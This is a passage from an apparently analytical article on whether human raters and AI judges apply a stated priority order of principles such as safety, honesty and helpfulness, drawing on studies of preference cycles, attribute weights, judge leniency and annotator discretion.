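When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. They also passed the random utility test, including Gemini, which had failed it in every individual set. But the pooled rankings matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

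A simple example shows how averaging can hide cycles. Suppose a judge compares A, B and C under two conditions.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second condition | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first condition, the judge usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the second, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Averaging the two conditions gives a consistent ranking of A, B, C, which the judge followed in neither. This is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox. A developer therefore has to look for cycles within each prompt and order of presentation before averaging.

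Some of the changes in how a model ranked the principles between groups may have been reasonable, because the descriptions differed in content and those within a group were not equally severe. These differences don't explain the changes that occurred when the same pairs appeared in the opposite order.

A judge's verdicts can be transitive in every set without being based on the right qualities. Wasson and colleagues point out that a process with no moral content could produce choices that fit a ranking. For example, a judge that always picks the longer response never produces a cycle. If the guidelines put safety first, this judge would still pass every test of transitivity, even though its verdicts don't depend on safety.

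## Whether raters and AI judges apply the priorities they are given

Raters' preferences can be free of cycles even if the raters don't follow the guidelines. To check whether they do, a developer also has to know how a rater compares two responses on each attribute, and which attribute the rater puts first when attributes conflict. Several recent studies measure one or both, but none gave raters a strict priority order to apply, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well raters would follow one.

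### What judges perceive and what they prioritise

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, divide a verdict into perception (which response has more of each attribute) and prioritisation (how much each attribute counts towards the overall choice). They had 21 AI judges choose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources. The judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, harmfulness and humour, one at a time. The judges made every attribute comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and the researchers counted only answers that were the same both times.

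The main analysis leaves out two small models because they usually picked whichever response came second. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

In one example, a user asks for the best home workout. One response lists exercises, and the other explains that the answer depends on the person. All 19 judges found the list more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers about insight all found the explanation more insightful. But overall, 11 judges preferred the list and 8 preferred the explanation. A written order ranking specificity and insight could settle a case like this.

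However, the 85.9% covers only a minority of comparisons. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on 22% of attributes. Agreement fell to 69.5% when the researchers used each judge's first answer without checking it against the second. On the same response pairs, judges then agreed about attributes no more often than about the overall winner.

To measure priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons:

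P(A over B) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dₖ is 1 if response A has more of attribute k, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weight wₖ measures how much attribute k counts, and b is a constant. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of choices.

Each judge's weights were stable. When the researchers fitted them separately to each half of the data, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect. But the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. If all the judges had shared the same priorities, estimation error would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94. Gemma 4 31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness, while Gemma 3 27B ranked empathy above correctness.

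None of these judges came close to following a strict order on its own. Harmfulness had the largest average weight, more than five times that of a typical attribute, but only about 6% of the total. For a strict order, the top attribute would need more than half of the total weight, so that all the others together could not outweigh it. Under the fitted weights, a more harmful response could win by having a more correct final answer and a better strategy. The 6% is approximate because many of the 87 attributes overlap and share weight.

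Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 cases, 21 of them chosen because AI judges disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. When they compared two answers about choosing a stand mixer, they all agreed on three attributes but split evenly on the winner. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and still disagree overall, but the sample is too small and selective to show how often they do. Raters also saw only two or three attributes per case, and making their overall choice first may have influenced their attribute comparisons.

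### Which attribute can safely stand first

Under a strict order, judges who disagree about the top attribute also disagree about the winner. The table shows how often all 21 judges agreed on seven of the attributes. The last column covers the cases where two judges chose different winners and gives the share in which both found a consistent difference.

| Attribute | Agreement, all pairs | Agreement, different winners | Both found a difference |
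|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.2% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.1% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.0% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Instruction adherence | 88.3% | 74.6% | 19.4% |
| Clarity | 82.1% | 70.1% | 26.7% |
| Final-answer correctness | 88.1% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 83.0% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more accurate only 64.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Judges who disagree about accuracy are more likely to choose different winners, so looking only at these cases makes agreement on accuracy seem lower and accounts for part of the 27-point gap. Across all pairs, the gap is 9 points.

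Harmfulness therefore looks like the safer choice for the top of an order, but judges often disagreed about whether there was any difference in harmfulness at all. Each of the 19 main judges found a consistent difference in about 13% of pairs, while any two judges both found one in only about 6%. If two judges applied a strict order and treated the rest as ties, the reported rates imply roughly these results on the top attribute:

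| Result on the top attribute | Harmlessness first | Factual accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pick the same response | 6% | 21% |
| The judges pick different responses | 0.3% | 4% |
| Only one judge finds a difference | 13% | 34% |
| Neither judge finds a difference | 81% | 42% |

With harmlessness first, the two judges would almost never contradict each other directly, but in about 13% of pairs, one would decide on harmlessness while the other went on to the next attribute. With accuracy first, only one judge would decide on the first attribute in about a third of pairs, and direct contradictions would be about ten times as common.

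Raters who can't record a tie would probably agree less about harmfulness. Dai and colleagues' annotators, who compared responses to prompts that often invited harm, agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. The high figure for AI judges depends on leaving out cases where either judge was inconsistent or saw no difference. Agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right, because they may share the same mistakes.

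Developers who rank honesty near the top of their priority order may get more consistent verdicts by asking raters to look for invented facts than by asking them to compare accuracy. Judges who chose different winners agreed far more often about which response had more hallucinations (made-up content) than about which was more accurate. But a response can be inaccurate without inventing anything, so asking only about invented facts would miss some errors.

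### Naming criteria compared with fitting weights

Cao and colleagues also tested two ways of changing a judge's priorities. For each judge and data source, they found the six attributes that best predicted the source's labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. The first way was to name these six attributes as criteria in the judge's prompt. The second was to leave the judge's attribute comparisons unchanged and fit new weights for the same six attributes. The table shows how often the results matched the labels on 11,765 pairs set aside for testing.

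| Judge | Original judge | Six criteria named in the prompt | Six weights fitted | All 87 weights fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

Naming the criteria improved every judge by 1 to 3 points. Fitting weights did better for three judges and made no real difference for the fourth. Across all 21 judges and 17 sources, fitting all 87 weights raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. Nearly a third of that gain came from one source, RM-Bench. The researchers used only RM-Bench pairs with a plain right answer and a heavily formatted wrong one, so length and formatting were enough to identify the right answer.

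The prompts named criteria without ranking them, so they gave the judges no rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a judge would follow an instruction to put harmlessness first. But it does show that listing criteria can change a judge's verdicts without giving it the intended priorities. For Qwen3.5-4B, naming the criteria raised accuracy but moved the judge's fitted weights further from those that best matched the labels. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons also predicted the overall choice less well.

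Fitting weights in this way doesn't rule out cycles. A fixed weighted total of grades is transitive, but Cao and colleagues add up weighted wins on each attribute and ignore the margins. With equal weights, this is the majority rule from the first section. In that section's example, weights of 3 for safety, 2 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness still produce the cycle, because honesty and helpfulness together outweigh safety. Weights of 5, 2 and 2 remove it, because they give the same verdicts as a strict order.

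### Strictness and overall impressions

Even when criteria are clear, judges must decide how strictly to apply them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a physiology question with explicit criteria. A good response had to name the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of gut contractions, but judges penalised incomplete explanations to different degrees. A filter removed about 25% of the 25,600 responses generated during training. GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the removed cases, suggesting it was consistently more lenient than the DeepSeek model it was paired with.

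A consistently lenient judge can still rank responses without cycles. But a developer who gives some pairs to a lenient judge and others to a strict one could get contradictory verdicts, even if both judges follow the same priority order. Having one judge grade all the responses to a prompt would be safer.

The prompt also affects leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while overall accuracy rarely changed much. So if a priority order starts with a pass mark for safety or honesty, changing the prompt or model could change which responses pass, even though the order stays the same.

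*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges often confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If good writing makes a response seem more honest, style can decide the verdict even when it ranks last in the priority order. People make a similar mistake, known as the halo effect, when a general impression affects their ratings of separate qualities. To reduce this risk, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests.

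One way to test whether a judge uses its stated criteria is to measure how well its scores on them explain its overall verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites figures showing that the scores explain 74% of the variation in overall verdicts for GPT-4o mini but only 10% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A judge that applied a strict order to its own scores should get a high figure, since a strict order on fixed grades can be written as a weighted total. A low figure could mean that the judge uses other criteria or that its verdicts are partly random. Even a judge with a high figure may put the criteria in the wrong order.

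### How much discretion annotators use

Human annotators also have room to set their own priorities. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares this freedom to the discretion of court judges, who have to apply broad principles that sometimes conflict. The paper studies two sets of human preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

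The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier project, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". For each principle, GPT-4o decided which of two responses followed it better, or that neither did. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured a response, or all those that did favoured the same one, which the researchers call consensus.

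Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. For pairs on which principles conflict, they count how often an annotator sides with each principle over each of the others, and convert these counts into priority scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. They then measure the difference between two annotators' rankings of the principles, from 0% if the rankings are identical to 100% if one is the reverse of the other.

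| Annotator | Arbitrary choices, HH-RLHF | Arbitrary choices, PKU-SafeRLHF | Difference from human priorities, HH-RLHF | Difference from human priorities, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model from Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model from Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
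| Mistral 7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

Raters in HH-RLHF went against the consensus of the 21 principles in 28.9% of cases, but they didn't necessarily break their instructions. They had never seen the principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some responses. Its low rate of arbitrary choices means little, because it was compared with its own judgments.

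The rate for people was half as high in PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators had much more detailed guidelines. This is consistent with the idea that written guidance makes choices more predictable, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

In HH-RLHF, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won all its conflicts, as the top principle in a strict order would. The raters, who hadn't been asked to apply a strict order, therefore seem to have had only rough priorities.

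In PKU-SafeRLHF, the priorities in people's overall preferences differed by 25.6% from those in the helpfulness labels and by 32.1% from those in the safety labels. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that helpfulness counted for more than safety in the overall choice. The evidence is weak, because each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Priorities can also get lost after annotation. The two reward models ranked the principles much as people did, but the chatbots trained with them did not. Both chatbots were slightly further from human priorities after RLHF than before. But the researchers measured this by asking the chatbots to choose between responses, so the chatbots' own responses could still have improved. If this result holds more widely, a developer would have to check the trained chatbot as well as the raters.

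### The case for an order that raters follow imperfectly

A priority order can reduce cycles even if raters sometimes ignore it. A rater who uses the majority rule on the three responses from the first section always produces a cycle. The majority rule and the strict order disagree only about A and C, so a rater who follows the order 80% of the time and the majority rule otherwise produces a cycle only 20% of the time.

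A written order also makes departures visible. If the guidelines put safety first, a developer can count the times a rater prefers a more helpful response to a safer one, ask for reasons, and retrain the rater or change the rule. The developer can't call those choices mistakes if the guidelines only ask for the better response. Cao and colleagues argue that explicit priorities make judges easier to audit and adapt. Buyl and colleagues argue more cautiously that a set of principles can't steer a model by itself, but can help people examine how annotators use their discretion.

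Such an audit needs a separate verdict on each attribute. The auditor first takes the pairs in which one response is safer and counts how often the rater chose it. Among pairs that tie on safety, the auditor checks how often the rater chose the more honest response, and so on down the order. This tests the order more directly than NVIDIA's analysis of written justifications did.

Only pairs that involve a trade-off can show whether a rater follows the priority order, because when one response is better on everything, a rater who ignores the order would often choose it too. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, about 10% of pairs involved a trade-off, so an auditor would need around 2,000 pairs to find 200 that do. If the rater followed the order in 90% of those 200, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

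### The case against

Raters who already weigh attributes consistently can start producing cycles if they only partly follow a priority order. In the example from OpenAI's instructions, fixed weights rank the responses C, B, A, and a strict order with truthfulness first ranks them A, B, C. A rater who has an 80% chance of following the strict order on each pair, and otherwise uses the fixed weights, produces a cycle 16% of the time. If that chance drops to 50%, the cycle rate rises to 25%, the same as for pure guessing.

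Better compliance would not always improve the labels, either. When two responses are nearly equal on the top attribute, a rater who follows the order perfectly may be choosing almost at random, as the earlier near-tie calculation shows. Some departures found in an audit may therefore have occurred because the rater noticed that the order gave a poor result. If a developer penalises every departure, raters will learn to hide their judgment instead of reporting problems with the rule.

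A written order can also make the data look more principled than it is. Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing", in which a process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. A rater who prefers the more helpful response can mark it as equally safe, and an auditor who relies on that rater's attribute verdicts would then find no departure from the order. Halo effects could produce the same result without intent to deceive. An auditor can reduce this risk by having other raters compare the attributes without seeing the overall verdict.
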